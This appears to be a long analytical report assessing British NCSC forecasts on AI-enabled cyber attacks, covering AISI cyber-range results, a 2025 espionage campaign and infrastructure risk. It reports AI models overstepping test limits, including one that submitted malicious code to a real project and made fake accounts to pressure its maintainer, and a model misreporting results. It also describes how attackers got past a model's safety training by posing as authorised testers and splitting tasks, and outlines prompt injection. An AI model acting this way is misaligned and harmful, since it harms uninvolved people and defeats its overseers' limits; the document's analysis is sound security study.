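attacks, of which only 45, or 32%, really involved an agent. The apparent share of AI-assisted attacks is 14%, nearly three times the true 5%. If the true number doubles to 100, the test flags 180. The real increase is 100% and the measured one is 29%. Errors of this sort therefore exaggerate how common AI-assisted attacks are, but understate how fast they are growing.

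### What distorts the count

Even with a perfect test, the number of known AI-assisted attacks would depend on how many victims report and how many investigators look. Leaving false alarms aside, the relation is

known cases = attacks × share reported × share recognised as AI-assisted

All three can change at once. Suppose the number of known cases quadruples between September and November. If the share of victims who report has grown by a quarter, and investigators recognise AI twice as often as before, the number of attacks has grown by a factor of

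4 ÷ (1.25 × 2) = 1.6

which is still a large increase in two months, but a good deal less than fourfold.

Security teams almost certainly got better at recognising AI-assisted attacks in the autumn. Before the FBI's alert, few had a reason to search their records for the word "artex". Afterwards any of them could do so in minutes, and could find attacks from September that they had first recorded as ordinary scanning. The current frameworks are also noisy, which raises the number of known cases, because a clumsy attack that sets off many alarms is more likely to reach the NCSC than a quiet one. If attackers adopt stealthier frameworks, the number of known cases could fall while the number of attacks keeps rising.

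Under-reporting, by contrast, makes attacks look less common than they are. Regnier said the Commission had kept quiet because publicity about its defensive measures could make them less effective. Companies may have more self-interested reasons, such as concern about customers or the share price. The reporting rate can also change. A warning from the FBI may encourage more victims to come forward, which would look like a rise in attacks.

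People also attach the AI label too freely. The FBI published its November alert during a run of outages that affected Microsoft 365, American air traffic and several banks. Stanton (2026), in *What is ARTEX?*, found no evidence connecting any of them with Artex, and officials had not attributed any to AI or to a cyber attack, but their timing could easily have led people to count them as AI incidents. Victims may also prefer to blame AI for an attack, since that sounds harder to prevent than a forgotten key. The terms vary too. The NCSC wrote about "AI-assisted" attacks, while the Swiss figure is for attacks involving AI agents. The FBI uses "super intelligence", the American government's current label for AI in general, even for a tool that runs on cheap commercial models.

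The largest omission is probably AI use that never touches the victim's network. When a criminal uses a chatbot to research a company, write a message to its accounts clerk or sort through stolen files, the victim's records look the same as if a person had done the work. The NCSC expects much hostile use of AI to be of this kind. Next year's review could still count an attack that used AI at all of these stages as ordinary phishing.

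## Whether AI brings new methods and can work without experts

The attackers the NCSC described in late November used AI agents, but they got in through familiar kinds of mistakes. In some cases an agent only gained a foothold from which a person could continue. This fits two judgements the agency had published three weeks earlier, that hostile actors will use AI more to enhance existing techniques than to find new vulnerabilities, and that people will still have to direct the AI and check its work. The first judgement is about novelty and the second about autonomy, so one could be wrong while the other is right. For example, an AI agent might break into a thousand companies by itself with methods from 2005, or an expert might use AI to invent a new method.

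### The Last Ones

The most systematic evidence on autonomy comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests leading AI models before and after release. It gives models short tasks that each test a single hacking skill. The Decoder reports that every leading model had solved all the basic ones by February 2026. A real intrusion is harder because each step depends on earlier ones, so AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model must attack from start to finish.

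One of these, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four separate parts. The model starts without any passwords and has to complete 32 steps, including finding vulnerabilities, stealing passwords and moving from machine to machine. The network is small and weakly defended, and AISI deliberately left a route through it, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

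Even a model that rarely fails at a single step will often fail to finish a chain this long. If the model succeeds at each step with probability *q* and a single failure ends the run, its chance of completing all 32 steps is *q*³². A model that gets 90% of steps right finishes only 3% of its runs. At 96.3% it finishes 30%, and at 98.4% it finishes 60%. These figures are only an illustration, because real agents can often retry a failed step, but they show why a slightly more reliable model can get much better results on a range.

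The results jumped in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it too within weeks. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an attack on industrial equipment.

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
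|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 runs | None |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 2 of 10 runs, later given as 3 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | 6 of 10 runs | 3 of 10 runs |

With only ten runs each, the gap between three successes and two is not meaningful, and chance could easily account for much of the rise from three to six. The first success on Cooling Tower is better evidence that the newer version had improved. AISI concluded that a company can make a model noticeably more capable without releasing a new one, so a test result can go out of date while the product's name stays the same.

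### Zero Energy

A weakness of all these results is that AISI had planted a way in for the models to find. Its newest range, Zero Energy, has no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into it without human help.

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the American security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped to review the security architecture. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that its protections include a special workstation for administrators, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and security software on the machines. The models started with a computer connected to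 the network and no login details. Their only objective was to gain administrative control of the research systems, and they had to work out how to do it themselves.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. GPT-5.6 Sol, released only in July, did not succeed, although AISI thinks it might have with more time or different instructions. News reports mostly cited GPT-6.2 Astra's best run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some compared those five hours with the five months AISI had needed to build the test. Thesis9 rightly objected that the time needed to build a test doesn't show how long human attackers would take to pass it.

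The perfect scores matter more than the speed. A model that solved the range 78% of the time would get 12 out of 12 only about one time in 20, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate is probably higher than that. The best score on the much easier Last Ones in April was 3 out of 10. But all 12 runs attacked the same network, so they are strong evidence that the model can reliably beat Zero Energy and much weaker evidence about what share of other companies it could break into.

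AISI was also struck that the models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired tools of their own, rather than only applying known tools. Zorz reports that the work drew on cryptography and operating system internals. AISI had not seen models work this way in its earlier ranges, perhaps partly because models have less reason to do so when a range has a planted route.

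The median cost of $168 is well below the £200 in the earlier example of a gang that became able to afford attacks on small victims. But it covers only the use of the model, and a gang would also have to choose its victims, hide its tracks and collect the money.

### What the range left out

AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). For the test, AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make OpenAI's models refuse or limit help with hacking. OpenAI launched the public model with tighter restrictions, and offers a more permissive version only to approved security specialists. The results therefore show what the model can do without those safeguards, and a criminal with an ordinary subscription would get much less help from it. This caveat will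 not apply to an open-weight model of similar ability, because people who run a model on their own machines can remove its safeguards.

The network also had no security team to notice an alarm and remove the intruder, only automatic protection, so the test cannot show whether the models would have escaped detection. A median run of 15.4 hours would give a company with security staff on duty around the clock plenty of time to react. But if the staff went home at six on Friday, the intruder would finish on Saturday morning, and even GPT-6 Astra's 42.6 hours would fit into the weekend.

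The models also started with more access than AISI had intended. A wrongly configured router let them make their traffic look as if it came from inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI therefore treats the test as one of "assumed compromise", in which the intruder already has a foothold. The next version will test getting in and moving around separately. Zero Energy is weak evidence about breaking in from the internet. But real companies make this kind of configuration mistake, and the attackers in the NCSC's November cases relied on such mistakes.

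Several smaller gaps made the range easier to attack. AISI had turned off a group of Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation. The systems also had no patches released since the end of August, so they were at least ten weeks out of date when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra. Such a delay is not unusual, because organisations tend to patch slowly.

Other features may have made Zero Energy harder to attack. Most organisations have cloud services, forgotten machines and staff whom an attacker can trick. Zero Energy had none of these, so there were fewer ways in. The models also had no internet access, so they could not look anything up. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) explains that AISI had already tightened its controls on such access after agents in an earlier test acted against real people. The institute calls the Zero Energy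 results "a floor, not a ceiling", because better software around the model, a larger budget or a person steering it could improve them. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, although the NCSC expects most attackers to use AI in that way.

In a second set of tests, the AI security company Irregular measured how well GPT-6 Astra finds unknown flaws in real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% on challenges rated "easy", from 15% to 30% on "medium" ones and from 17% to 39% on "hard" ones. Neither model solved any challenges at the top level, "elite". The difficulty ratings are evidently rough, because both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones.

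These two kinds of test correspond to the two ways a model can reach "Critical", OpenAI's highest level of cyber risk. The model must be able either to develop working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human intervention, or to devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. AISI thinks its results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models, and they fit the second criterion well. Irregular's results for GPT-6 Astra do not meet the first. A model may therefore be rated Critical even if it cannot yet exploit the best-protected products.

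### An espionage campaign run mostly by AI

AISI's ranges can show what a model can do in tests set up by experts, but not how much real attackers trust it to do. The best-known real case is a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. Anthropic attributed it with high confidence to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September. The group broke into a small number of the organisations before Anthropic banned the accounts.

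Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each campaign, for example to approve the use of stolen passwords or decide which data to take. They got round Claude's safety training by pretending to work for a security company doing authorised tests, and by splitting the attack into small tasks that looked harmless.

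Many security researchers were unconvinced. Anthropic published no technical traces, such as the internet addresses the attackers had used, so outsiders could not check the account or search their own networks for the same intruders. Kevin Beaumont, who also helped discredit the MIT ransomware paper, made this complaint and added that security products could already detect the attackers' methods. Dan Tentler, the founder of the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. Anthropic had also first announced that the attack made thousands of requests per second, but had to correct this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

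The headline percentage is hard to interpret because it may count either actions or effort. If it counts actions, a high figure is unsurprising, because software has always carried out most of the actions in an intrusion. A conventional scanner that checks 10,000 machines for one known flaw would score 99.9%. If it counts effort, the 10 to 20% left to people still limits how much faster the group can work. By the earlier formula for the speed of a whole intrusion, AI can make the campaign at most five times faster if people do 20% of the work, and at most ten times faster if they do 10%.

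Even with these doubts, the case supports the NCSC's judgement about supervision, because the attackers had to check Claude's results. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery. Anthropic called these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. An account written mainly to promote the model would probably have left them out.

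Zero Energy suggests that this obstacle was much smaller by late 2026. A model that kept trying passwords that did not work could not have solved a hardened network 12 times in a row, so the model must have caught most of its errors, or at least recovered from them. Errors are easier to catch on the range than in real espionage, however, because the model either controls the research systems or it doesn't. A spy who asks for a ministry's most valuable documents has no such simple test of whether the model found them.

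The word "direct" in the NCSC's judgement also covers two very different jobs. Someone must decide which ministry to spy on, which takes political knowledge. Someone may also have to decide what to try when the first route in fails, which takes years of technical experience. The attackers of 2025 apparently needed people for both jobs, whereas the models in Zero Energy needed only a goal. People may well keep directing attacks as long as attacks serve human purposes, but if all they do is choose the target, the shortage of experts no longer limits how many attacks a group can run.

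In AISI's test, experts still prepared the starting machine, connected the model to its tools and kept it running. But this work has to be done well only once, and software such as Artex has already shown how quickly other people can copy it.

### Whether the NCSC has changed its mind

The NCSC responded to Zero Energy in a post by Peter Haigh on the day AISI published the results. In the post, as quoted by KBY Technologies, Haigh calls the results "a significant step up in cyber capability" but warns against reading them as proof that AI can reliably breach any hardened organisation today. The agency thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, particularly those that do not meet Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic security measures, or the Cyber Assessment Framework, a more demanding standard. It adds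 that defenders could probably detect such attacks.

This is looser language than the agency uses in its assessments. "Possible" is not on the yardstick, and together with "likely" it could mean almost anything from a small chance to 75%. "A proportion" is also unspecified, so the statement would be true of a model that could breach only one network in a hundred. The agency wrote the blog post quickly, so some vagueness is understandable, but the post is too vague to treat as an amended forecast.

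In one sense the post still fits within the assessment of 3 November, because the judgement on autonomy is about what attackers will choose to do, while AISI tested what models can do. A gang may have access to a capable agent and still keep a person in charge. The NCSC also helped to design Zero Energy, so its analysts presumably knew that AISI was about to run a harder test.

The 2026 assessment came out a week before AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra, so it could not take the result into account. The test affects the main reason for expecting people to stay involved, which is that models make mistakes only an expert would notice. The NCSC's post also advises organisations that any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier is now likely to be out of date. That includes its own assessment of May 2025, which called fully automated advanced attacks unlikely by 2027.

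The timetable is the biggest problem for the November judgement. AISI reports that open-weight models trail the leading ones by four to six months, so the NCSC expects them to reach comparable abilities, probably during 2027. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. If the lag stays the same, an open-weight equivalent would appear between mid-March and mid-May 2027. The lag could lengthen, for instance if developers of open-weight models hold back their most dangerous ones. But the NCSC's assessment covers the period to 2028. Even if an equivalent appeared only in May 2027, attackers would have seven months to use it before 2028 begins, and more than a year and a half before 2028 ends.

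On balance, the NCSC's judgement on autonomy still describes most attacks in 2026 fairly, but it now looks doubtful as a forecast for 2028. The NCSC has not withdrawn it, and nobody has reported which term from the probability yardstick applies to it, so we can't say how far the agency's confidence should fall. Attackers with little to lose will probably give up supervision first. A criminal who runs cheap agents against thousands of small companies loses little if half of them make mistakes and set off alarms, but an intelligence service could lose an operation it has spent a year preparing.

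### New flaws, new techniques and new classes of attack

The judgement on novelty depends on what counts as new. A new flaw is a previously unreported mistake in a particular program, which the program's maker can fix with a patch. A new technique is a way of attacking that works against many programs or defeats a protection people had relied on, so a single patch may not be enough. A new class of attack, which is rare, exploits a kind of weakness that defenders did not know to look for. One example is SQL injection, described by researchers in the late 1990s, in which an attacker types a database command into a box on a website and the database runs it. Another is the Spectre and Meltdown attacks, disclosed in 2018, which extract secrets from processors by exploiting the shortcuts they use to run faster. In both cases defenders had to re-examine a large share of the world's systems.

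AI has found new flaws, including two in PHP that led Edinburgh City Council to take its site offline. PHP's developers issued emergency fixes on 21 October 2026. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used models from OpenAI and Google, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). News of the flaws leaked early, and TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites because they feared attackers would use AI to exploit the flaws before the fixes arrived. By 26 October, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

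The PHP flaws seem to have been new examples of an old type. Their nickname, PHP2Shell, suggests a familiar danger, because a shell is a program for typing commands to a computer, and attackers have tried to run commands on other people's web servers for decades. Software updates also removed the flaws, and updates would not have been enough against a new class of attack. The flaws still forced the BBC to restrict its site.

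The NCSC claims that hostile actors will use AI more for existing techniques than for finding vulnerabilities. This holds only because the claim compares how hostile actors use AI, rather than judging how well AI can find new flaws. The known discoveries have come mostly from researchers and companies, and attackers had exploited very few of the flaws that Garrity traced to AI. The attacks the NCSC saw in the autumn also relied on old weaknesses. It would be wrong to infer from the claim that AI is poor at finding new flaws.

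The claim is most likely to fail on new techniques. AISI describes the Astra models' work on Zero Energy as "original and experimental security research", and Zorz writes that they devised new techniques to get past obstacles. These techniques may be new to the models or the test but already known to experienced attackers. Still, the models did more than speed up a known procedure, since nobody had given them one. No public report shows a hostile actor using a technique that AI invented. The NCSC is right about attackers so far, but its reassurance depends on how long they take to get such models and learn to use them.

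There is no public example of attackers using a new class of attack that AI discovered. The Five Eyes agencies did not predict one in June either, although they talked of transformation. According to Mishcon de Reya's summary, they expected AI to intensify existing activity "rather than simply" replace it with entirely new methods. The NCSC's claim is strongest on this point, but the lack of examples is weaker evidence than it seems, because new classes of attack appear perhaps a few times in a decade and models that do original security research have existed for only a few months.

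AI has, however, given attackers one new class of target. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page, and an AI model that reads the text follows them. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, rejects the comparison some people make with SQL injection, in which a system also mistakes data for commands. Programmers can keep data and commands strictly apart in a database, but a language model reads both as a single text, and no patch reliably separates them. A company that lets an AI agent read its email is therefore open to this attack even if it has installed every update.

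## Who will attack, for what ends, and the forecast for critical infrastructure

The NCSC expects AI to change how hostile actors work far more than what they want. It calls a fundamental change in their goals "unlikely", which means a probability of 25 to 35%. Even when AI makes hacking easier, governments still spy on Britain because of rivalries over power, trade and territory, and criminals still break into companies for money.

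The last two years fit this view. In December 2024 the NCSC described Iranian hackers as aggressive, and North Korea as intent on collecting intelligence and raising money to get round sanctions. It called ransomware the most pervasive threat to British organisations. Although AI models had become far more capable since 2024, the review of November 2026 describes attackers with much the same aims. But attackers had used AI agents widely for only a few months by then, so the judgement has barely been tested.

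### China, Russia, Iran and the criminals

China's state hackers are best known for espionage, such as the campaign that used Claude Code against about 30 organisations. In his June 2026 lecture at RUSI, Horne warned that adversaries were also "prepositioning" throughout British critical infrastructure. They gain a foothold in peacetime and keep it so they can cause mass disruption if a conflict begins. According to The Record's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure* (2026), he gave Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-linked campaign against American infrastructure, as the clearest example. Such intruders must stay unnoticed, perhaps for years. AI can help them find more footholds and replace lost ones, but a framework as noisy as Artex would expose them.

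Russia is now more willing to cause damage. *UK cyber agency warns of AI-powered ransomware on infrastructure by 2028* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the review calls it the most audacious cyber threat. Horne said that Russia intentionally keeps its campaigns below the threshold of armed conflict. He also described sustained attempts to get into British military networks, which is closer to ordinary spying. Ric Derbyshire of Orange Cyberdefense, quoted by Professional Security (2026), argues that states often attack public services to undermine trust, and that the doubt an attack creates can matter more than the technical damage. If the aim is to undermine trust, many small failures may be as effective as a large one, and AI makes small attacks cheaper.

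The review also cites Iran-linked groups as evidence that cyber operations can cause indiscriminate disruption at scale. Horne added that Iran targets individuals it sees as a threat to its government. To find and deceive one exile, an agency has to learn who her friends are, what she reads and which messages she would trust. An AI model can do much of that research, so an agency with the same motive as before could follow hundreds of people instead of a dozen.

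Criminals attack for money, and Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Faces a Cyber ‘Perfect Storm’ Driven by Tech Advances* reports that ransomware was still the most prevalent threat to most firms in April 2026. It also reports that Horne attributed most nationally significant threats directly to states. North Korea fits neither group neatly, because it is a state that hacks partly for revenue. Jamie Collier of Google's threat intelligence group told the magazine that states are hard to compare because they have very different strategic goals.

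China, Russia and Iran have repeatedly denied accusations of this kind, as The Straits Times notes.

Outsiders have to infer attackers' goals from their behaviour, which is often ambiguous. Horne said the NCSC regularly finds and stops breaches "before their intent becomes clear". On the first day, an intruder in a water company's network looks much the same whether the plan is to steal documents, prepare sabotage or lock files for a ransom. Even China's intent to use AI against British infrastructure is only "highly likely", according to Horne, which leaves a 10 to 20% chance that it has none. Because attackers' current goals are this uncertain, outsiders would also take a long time to notice a change in them.

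### The same aims, different victims

An attacker can keep the same goal and still choose different targets. In the invented example below, AI cuts a gang's costs by 80% for every attack and changes nothing else. The gang's profit is the expected payment minus the cost.

| Victim | Expected payment | Cost without AI | Profit without AI | Cost with AI | Profit with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large manufacturer | 5% of £1,000,000 = £50,000 | £20,000 | £30,000 | £4,000 | £46,000 |
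| Small water company | 4% of £300,000 = £12,000 | £15,000 | −£3,000 | £3,000 | £9,000 |
| Village garage | 3% of £10,000 = £300 | £2,000 | −£1,700 | £400 | −£100 |

The gang wants money throughout, but AI makes attacking the water company profitable, where before it would have lost money. The gang sees the attack as just another source of income, but it could cause problems with the town's drinking water. Attacking the garage would still lose the gang money, but only £100.

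The gang may still leave the water company alone. If its staff can handle only ten negotiations at a time, it will choose manufacturers as long as it can find them. Attacking a water supply would also attract far more attention from police and intelligence agencies. If the gang puts the expected cost of that attention at £10,000, its £9,000 profit becomes a £1,000 loss. AI does little to reduce this cost, so once attacks are cheap, fear of governments may be the main reason profit-seeking gangs avoid infrastructure.

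In The IT Nerd's *UK warns AI-powered ransomware will likely target critical infrastructure by 2028* (2026), Joshua Marpet of the security company Finite State estimates that a new zero-day costs $10,000, but says an attacker could instead spend 20 minutes using free AI to produce a phishing email and some code. To develop advanced malware, someone could build a private AI system for about $120,000, run a free Chinese model on it, and recover the money with one or two ransoms. Marpet's employer sells security, and he gives no source for the numbers, but the hardware costs the same however many victims a gang attacks. At $120,000, that is $12,000 per victim for ten victims and $120 for a thousand. A gang that has bought the machines therefore has a strong reason to keep using them, even on victims it used to ignore.

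States also have to choose their targets, so a spy agency with a hundred trained hackers will send them to ministries and arms companies first. With AI, it can add local councils, small suppliers and the firms that maintain other people's computers. States preparing access to use in a war have a similar reason to target small organisations, because a foothold in one minor supplier is worth little, but footholds in 300 could be valuable. The judgement that goals will stay the same is therefore no reassurance to small organisations.

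### Newcomers with other aims

New attackers can change the overall mix of goals even if existing attackers keep theirs. The NCSC has expected newcomers since May 2025, and Derbyshire expects open-weight models to give a much broader range of adversaries capabilities that only well-resourced groups used to have. In a hypothetical case, 100 groups can attack infrastructure, and five of them mainly want to cause disruption. AI then enables another 100 groups, 30 of which want disruption. The share of groups that want disruption rises from 5% to 17.5%, and their number rises sevenfold, from five to 35.

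Newcomers could include extremists, angry former employees and teenagers looking for fame. They would be a particular danger to infrastructure because they do not need anybody to pay them. The water company in the example was safe from the gang partly because an attack brought too much trouble for the money, but someone who wants attention would welcome that trouble. Governments also find it harder to deter a few scattered individuals than a state, which has embassies, trade and an army to lose.

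There is little sign of this so far. Hughes and his co-authors found that AI had given novices on open forums little help, and that anyone who wanted to knock a website offline could already rent a service to do it. The FBI described the users of Artex as criminals and states, both familiar kinds of attacker. But interfering with a pump or a power line is much harder than knocking a website offline, so would-be saboteurs may still lack the means despite these rental services. Better open-weight models might remove that obstacle.

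The NCSC's judgement is fairly safe if "hostile actors" meant the groups that attack Britain today. If it meant everyone who will be attacking Britain in 2028, newcomers could prove the judgement wrong. The chance of a fundamental change is then higher, and the upper end of the 25 to 35% range seems more reasonable than the lower.

### Intrusions without a hostile sponsor

Martin reported that AI models reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026. No hostile state or criminal was behind them. Google said in September that its Gemini model had breached three companies during one such test.

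*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes a related case in more detail. During an AISI test in July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI had given the model internet access and switched off its cyber safeguards. AISI says no harm resulted. When researchers replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real person uninvolved in the test did not make it attack less often. The model often described such an attack as harmful when asked about it separately.

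These cases show that a list of hostile actors no longer covers every source of intrusions. The testers had set the models a task, and the models continued it beyond the limits of the test. This is consistent with the NCSC's judgement, which is about the aims of states, criminals and other hostile people. But a company that finds a test model in its systems still has to shut those systems down, search them and change its passwords, even if no one intended the intrusion.

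Investigators could also blame the wrong party, which could be serious during a diplomatic crisis. An AI agent that tries stolen passwords in a power company's network leaves similar traces whether a foreign intelligence service or a careless tester started it. Criminals' agents might overreach as the test models did. If a gang uses an agent to attack an accountancy firm whose computers connect to a hospital's, the agent might go on to attack the hospital even if the gang would have preferred to avoid it. No such case is publicly known, and the known overreach happened in tests that asked models to hack, so it is hard to say how often it would happen elsewhere.

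### Horne's figure of 200 infrastructure incidents

Two reports of Horne's June lecture give incompatible versions of its figure for infrastructure incidents. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* gives more than 200 incidents in the year to May 2026, about 75% of them believed to be linked to states. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026) dates the 200 to between January and May 2026, and its opening sentence links all of them to hostile states.

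RUSI's version is preferable because RUSI hosted the lecture and other reports support its dates. The Record and Reuters' *UK says three-quarters of cyberattacks on critical systems are linked to hostile* (2026) also give the year to May. Infosecurity Magazine's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber-Attacks on UK Critical Infrastructure, NCSC Warns* (2026) and Professional Security specify June 2025 to May 2026. Computer Weekly applies the three-quarters figure to "the past year", which does not fit its opening. Its reporter may have taken "to May 2026" to mean from the start of 2026.

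Two hundred incidents come to about 17 a month over a year, but 40 a month over five months. If three-quarters of them have links to states, the correct figure is about 12 or 13 state-linked incidents a month, so Computer Weekly's opening makes them look more than three times as frequent.

The correct figure includes the "supporting ecosystem" of infrastructure, so some of the victims were suppliers, and nobody has published how many. It also presumably counts some incidents that the NCSC stopped before they did any damage. The attribution to states is the agency's belief, and it gave no level of confidence. Horne did not link about 50 of the incidents to states. These presumably include criminal attacks and cases where nobody knows who was responsible, and they are more relevant to a forecast about ransomware.

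### What would fulfil the forecast for 2028

Journalists and commentators have worded the NCSC's forecast about AI-powered malware slightly differently. In Martin's account such malware "would be used" in an attack. The Straits Times has an attack "involving" it, and Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs wrote in The IT Nerd that it "will feature". All the versions have the same four conditions:

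- The attack has to be a ransomware attack.
- The victim has to be part of the UK's critical national infrastructure.
- The attackers have to use AI-powered malware.
- All this has to happen by 2028.

A single attack could meet these conditions, even if it failed and nobody lost power, water or medical care. The victim could be a bank, a hospital or a power station, and the wording does not exclude an attack that reaches only the office computers. The AI-powered part need not do the main damage. The forecast would arguably be fulfilled if one small program used AI to look for passwords and ordinary ransomware then locked the files.

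Criminals were already meeting most of the conditions before the NCSC made the forecast. In 2024 a ransomware attack on Synnovis, a supplier to the National Health Service, had what the NCSC called a significant impact on citizens. The main uncertainty is what "AI-powered malware" means. It could mean only malware that calls an AI model while it runs, or it could include any malware that criminals wrote or altered with AI. Under the broader definition the forecast may already have come true, because the NCSC judged in May 2025 that attackers were almost certainly using AI to write basic malware. Marpet says that what the NCSC predicts is "already happening", but his example is a phishing email written by AI, which fits neither definition.

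Some invented numbers show how low the bar is. Say there are 20 ransomware attacks a year on British critical infrastructure, and that AI-powered malware features in one in 20 of them, independently of the others. The chance of at least one such case among *n* attacks is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

About 23 attacks would occur in the 14 months from the review to the start of 2028, and the chance of at least one case would be 69%, which is "likely". About 43 would occur in the 26 months to the end of 2028, and the chance would be 89%, which is "highly likely". The yardstick term therefore depends on whether "by 2028" means the start or the end of that year. On these assumptions, the forecast is correct even though 19 out of 20 ransomware attacks on infrastructure involve no AI-powered malware.

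It may be difficult to tell when the forecast has come true, because malware that a criminal wrote with AI may look like any other malware, and victims often don't disclose attacks. The NCSC could know about a case that fits the forecast years before the public does, and it might never publish it.

Horne made a more demanding forecast in June, that by 2028 attackers would use AI to exploit known vulnerabilities in old technology "at scale" across critical infrastructure. A single incident would not be enough to fulfil it. Reports differ on the forecast's stated probability. RUSI and Computer Weekly both give "likely", while The Record quotes "highly likely" from an NCSC assessment, which is probably closer to the original wording. This forecast deserves more attention than the one about ransomware, because it describes a widespread problem and is more informative about what infrastructure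 operators will face.

The headlines that left out "ransomware", including the NCSC's own, changed the event being forecast as well as how certain the forecast sounded. Without that word, the claim covers a broader event, so it must be at least as probable as the original. After the Artex attacks in the autumn, Britain may well have already had "AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure" in the literal sense. But readers of such headlines probably imagine a blackout, which is a much narrower event than the one the NCSC forecast, and the agency has published no probability for it.

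### What such harm looks like

Infrastructure is vulnerable partly because computers now control so much physical equipment. Horne's examples included electricity switching, sluice gates, dams and heating. Krell says operators are slow to repair the software because a faulty update could cause the kind of outage they want to avoid, for example by disabling a controller at a water treatment works. He adds that ransomware gangs make money from the same fear, since an operator that cannot tolerate an interruption has more reason to pay.

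Three recent attacks give an idea of the possible harm. ABC News describes all three and Constantin covers two, but neither reports that AI played any part. That does not rule out its use, since investigators often cannot see whether an attacker used AI. But no public evidence connects AI with these attacks, so they serve only as examples of what AI might make more common.

An attack on Poland's electricity grid in December 2025 could have cut power to 500,000 people in winter, but it failed. Britain and the EU blamed Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's security service. The reported aim was disruption, with no mention of a ransom. A similar Russian attack on Britain without ransomware would not fulfil the NCSC's ransomware forecast, even if it used the most advanced AI available.

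In October 2026 attackers interfered with refrigeration systems in several French supermarkets. Horne said this showed how easily hostile actors could exploit civilian infrastructure. Few people think of refrigeration as a target, but if chilled food gets too warm and a shop does not know for how long, it has to throw the food away, even if the attacker lost control within an hour. The British government includes food among its critical sectors, and although a single supermarket would hardly count as critical national infrastructure, hundreds attacked on the same day might. AI could plausibly matter here because one person could attack a few shops, while attacking a whole chain takes a lot of repetitive work.

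The 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover did the greatest known economic damage of the three. The company reported direct costs of about £196 million, and its suppliers suffered too. The NCSC said the attack contributed to the UK economy growing by only 0.1% in the third quarter of that year. Malicious cyber activity costs British organisations £14.7 billion a year, according to government research cited by the agency, so the direct costs of this attack equal about 1.3% of the annual total. The forecast covers only critical national infrastructure, which does not include car factories. A gang could therefore fulfil it by using AI-powered malware to lock one hospital's booking system for an afternoon, but not by using it to stop Jaguar Land Rover's production again.

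## Whether attackers or defenders gain more

How much harm AI does to hospitals, shops and power stations also depends on how much it helps their defenders. The NCSC seems to have given two different answers, about six weeks apart, on whether attackers or defenders gain more. On 21 September 2026 David Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, wrote that defenders cannot use AI in the way attackers can. On 3 November the agency wrote in its Annual Review that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders".

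According to Martin, the NCSC's reason is that defenders own or run the systems under attack. They can install monitoring tools, change the systems as they like, and decide what counts as acceptable behaviour. For example, the food distributor can ban warehouse computers from connecting to the payroll system. An intruder who takes over a warehouse computer doesn't know about this rule and may set off an alarm on the first attempt to reach payroll.

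### Chismon's argument

In the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026), Chismon starts from security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that all offensive problems are technical and all defensive problems are political. Chismon's examples of technical problems include whether an attacker has an exploit for a particular flaw and how to avoid detection. Defensive problems are political in that other people have to accept the solution, such as the sales manager whose ordering system will be offline for an evening.

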